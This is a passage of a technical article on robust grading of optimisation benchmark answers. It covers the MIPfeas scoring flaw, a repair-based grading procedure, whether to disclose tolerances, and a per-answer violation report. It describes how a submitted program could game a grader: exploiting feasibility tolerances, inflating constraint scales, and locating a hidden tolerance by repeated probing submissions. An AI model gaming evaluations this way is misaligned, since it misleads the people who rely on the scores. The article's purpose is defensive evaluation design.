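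| Guo and Bereyhi | 10⁻⁶ for inequalities, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² for equations | continuous problems only | no more than 0.01% worse than the reference | optimal |

### A formula that rewards impossible values

GAMS, which makes modelling software, runs a benchmark called MIPfeas that measures how quickly solvers find good answers. It gives each solver 600 seconds on each of 233 MIPLIB problems, all converted to minimisation. At every moment the solver has a penalty. The penalty is 2 until the solver finds its first answer, and after that it is usually

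```
(v − v*) / max(|v|, |v*|)
```

where v is the objective of the best answer so far and v* is the optimal or best known value. If v and v* have opposite signs, the penalty is 1. The solver's score on the problem is its average penalty over the run, and lower is better.

GAMS gives the range of scores as 0 to 2. That is correct as long as v never falls below v*, but the formula allows a negative penalty if it does. For the plant with a true minimum of £1,018, a solver that finds the true optimum after one second scores 2/600, or 0.0033. If it instead finds the leaked answer of £18.009 after one second, its penalty from then on is −0.982 and its score is −0.977, which is far better than 0, the best score in the stated range.

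The rule for opposite signs also makes the penalty jump. If the reference is £10, an impossible value of £0.01 has a penalty of −0.999, while −£0.01, which is slightly lower and also impossible, has a penalty of 1.

A negative score also lowers the benchmark's arithmetic mean, by about 0.004 in the plant example. The main ranking, however, uses a geometric mean, calculated after adding 0.001 to every score. A score of −0.977 would still be negative after this addition, so it would have no logarithm.

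GAMS's description doesn't mention a minimum penalty of zero or a separate feasibility check. The objective values come from the solvers' progress reports at default settings, so what counts as an answer depends on each solver's tolerances. The published averages are all positive, but some individual penalties could still be slightly negative. GAMS has released the scripts and the logs of the non-commercial solvers, so users can check those logs for negative penalties.

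Replacing negative penalties with zero would protect the ranking but could hide real improvements, because some of the reference values may be only the best known. The benchmark should set these penalties to zero and also keep the answers for a strict check. Designers of scoring formulas can find this kind of fault by trying three values: one just better than the reference, one far better, and one with the opposite sign.

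### A grading procedure

The procedure below is for a linear problem with some whole-number variables, where b is the right-hand side of a constraint. The grader uses its own model and data throughout.

```
for each constraint:
    reject unless violation ≤ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ |b|
for each variable that must be whole:
    reject unless |x_i − nearest integer| ≤ 10⁻⁵
raw      = objective of the submitted values
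repaired = objective after rounding the integers, fixing them,
           and re-solving for the other variables
           (reject if no feasible answer exists)
score    = the worse of raw and repaired
if score is better than the dual bound:
    hold the answer for inspection
```

Keeping the model and data in the grader prevents a program from changing the stock of planks or weakening a constraint by changing its units, but someone has to write the model for every problem. They also have to choose sensible units, because rescaling a model can change the result of any of the usual tolerance tests, as Gleixner (2024) notes in a lecture on numerics. Gurobi recommends keeping a model's coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other, preferably between 10⁻³ and 10⁶.

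Recomputing the objective adds almost no work and prevents misreported values from affecting the grade. In one of Tso and colleagues' portfolio tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview output a return of 105.7 when the correct figure was 0.1057. A grader that used the reported value would have recorded a return 1,000 times too high.

The constraint test is the mixed test described earlier. A much smaller relative part, such as 10⁻⁹, would be ample for the grader's own rounding errors, but the grader would then reject answers that some solvers accept under their own tolerances. SCIP divides the violation by |b| or 1, whichever is larger, so at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ its answer may exceed a limit of 1,000 by 0.001. With a relative part of 10⁻⁹, the grader would allow an excess of only 0.000002. A relative part of 10⁻⁶ allows about 0.001, and on a limit of 10¹⁰ it allows about 10,000. That would be far too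 loose if the grader scored the submitted values unchanged, but the later repair removes the excess.

When b is zero, only the absolute part of the tolerance remains, which can be too strict for constraints with very large flows. The author can then set a fixed scale for the constraint, such as the depot's capacity. The scale should never come from the submitted values, because a program could raise it by sending goods round in a loop.

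Rounding the integer variables, fixing them and re-solving stops an answer from gaining through slightly fractional values in big-M constraints, and it takes one linear program per answer. Scoring the re-solved objective also removes any gain from the feasibility tolerance, apart from the small error the re-solve leaves. If that error could change a ranking, the grader can re-solve in exact arithmetic.

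The repair must not raise the score of a poor answer. Suppose a program submits 3 tables and 1 metre of shelving, worth £321. Re-solving with 3 tables fixed gives 2 metres and £342, so the program would get credit for shelving it never proposed. To prevent this, the procedure uses the worse of the raw and repaired objectives. The plan with 2.01 metres has a raw objective of £342.21 and a repaired one of £342, so its score is £342.

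Some problems allow a simpler repair. In Guo and Bereyhi's power problem, the grader can scale all the allocations by the same factor so that they total exactly 60. For Gemini's list the factor is 60/60.0105, or 0.99983. The objective is zero at zero power and rises more slowly as power increases, so reducing the allocations by 0.0175% lowers its value by at most 0.0175%. o4-mini's list would lose at most 0.75%. Both lists would keep nearly all of their score, whereas they scored zero under the strict limit.

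The grader would need a wider limit than the one in the procedure to accept these two lists. Widening it no longer inflates the scores, so the choice depends on the purpose of the task. Correcting a 0.75% overspend is reasonable if the task tests whether a model understands how to divide the power, but if it tests whether the model can keep to a budget, the grader is doing part of the model's work.

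Comparing the score with the dual bound catches faults that nobody anticipated. The grader should use the bound, not the reference optimum. The workshop run stopped at £340 with a bound of £346.67, so capping scores at that reference would take £2 from a program that found the true optimum of £342. A bound from an ordinary solver also contains rounding error, so the grader needs either a small margin or a safe bound. If a repaired answer is clearly better than the bound, the fault is most likely in the bound or the grader's own model, and reducing the score to the bound would hide it. For open problems, the bound may be too weak to help, as it is for the 26 circles.

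A grader that can't repair answers can treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than the tolerance could add to a score. For 26 circles and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, that is 0.0000156. Real improvements smaller than this then don't count unless the team claiming one supplies a strictly feasible answer.

Ties can also make the ranking inconsistent. With sums of 2.635960, 2.635970 and 2.635980, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. Rounding all scores down to multiples of 0.0000156 gives a consistent order, although two almost equal scores can still round to different values. Neither ties nor rounding is safe for a MIP. In the workshop with 14.9999 planks, a tolerance of 0.0001 was worth £7, so the grader has to either repair the solution or check it strictly.

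### Whether to tell the model the limit

Readers of the results always need to know the tolerance, because they can't compare scores without it. It is less clear whether the prompt should also include it.

An entrant who doesn't know the tolerance can't tell whether an ordinary solver's answer will pass, or whether an exact method is at a disadvantage, as it was on g03 in the CEC competition. But a program that knows the tolerance can add it to the stock of planks. Guo and Bereyhi's sample prompt gives the budget without the tolerance. Their feedback on an invalid list gives the total and the requirement that it be less than the budget, which directs the model towards the true constraint.

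Keeping the tolerance secret doesn't protect a grader that accepts repeated submissions. Suppose a program is told only that the workshop's limit is between 0 and 0.02 planks. It can submit a plan with an excess of 0.01, and the result shows which half of the range contains the limit. Fifteen submissions, each halving the range, locate the limit to within a millionth of a plank. A published limit may also reach later models through their training data.

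If the grader repairs answers before scoring them, it can publish everything, including the tolerance, because exploiting the tolerance doesn't improve the score. The prompt should say that the constraints are exact and that the tolerance only decides which answers the grader will repair. If repair is impossible, the prompt should leave out the tolerance and ask for strictly feasible answers, and the grader should recheck the top-scoring ones at a tighter tolerance. The prompt should warn about this second check, because some answers submitted in good faith will fail it.

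### A report for one answer

The MIPLIB checker already reports the largest constraint and integrality violations, and Guo and Bereyhi recommend that future benchmarks measure the size of violations. Tso and colleagues publish results at four thresholds for the objective. A fuller report would give both the violation sizes and the results at each objective threshold for every answer.

The example below uses the plant that costs £1,000 to open, with M = 10⁶, a demand of 9 units, and a subcontractor who charges £150 a unit. The program returned y = 0.000009 and assigned all 9 units to the "closed" plant.

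| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest absolute violation | 0 |
| Largest relative violation | 0 |
| Largest integrality violation | 0.000009 (y) |
| Largest violation after rounding | 9 units (x ≤ My) |
| Raw objective | £18.009 |
| Repaired objective | £1,350 |
| Dual bound | £1,018 |
| Solver and version | Gurobi 11.0 |
| Settings, read after the run | feasibility 10⁻⁶, integrality 10⁻⁵, MIP gap 0, presolve off |
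| Grader's limits | 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ \|b\| for constraints, 10⁻⁵ for whole numbers |
| Score | £1,350 |

The first three rows look like those of an excellent answer, but the fourth shows the leak. The raw objective is about £1,000 below the dual bound.

The report should give the solver's version because results can change between versions. In MIPfeas, HiGHS 1.12.0 proved 103 of the 233 problems optimal, and version 1.15.1 proved 107 on the same processor. If speed counts towards the score, the report should also give the hardware, the random seed and the order of the constraints. Koch and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of 67 problems 100 times each. On every problem, the slowest order took at least 1.29 times as long as the fastest, and on one it took 915 times as long.

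The last part of the report gives the score at several tolerances. The grader can apply other limits to the submitted answer, or it can run the program again with the solver's integrality tolerance changed to match. The two tests give different information:

| Integrality tolerance | Submitted answer, raw | Submitted answer, repaired | Program run again, raw | Program run again, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
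| 10⁻⁴ | £18.009 | £1,350 | £18.009 | £1,350 |
| 10⁻⁵ | £18.009 | £1,350 | £18.009 | £1,350 |
| 10⁻⁶ | rejected | rejected | £1,018 | £1,018 |
| 10⁻⁹ | rejected | rejected | £1,018 | £1,018 |

With an integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁶, y = 0.000009 no longer counts as zero, so the solution must either open the plant or pay the subcontractor, and the solver opens the plant. Grading on the raw objective would reward the program for keeping the looser tolerance, whereas under the repaired objective the looser tolerance makes its result £332 worse.
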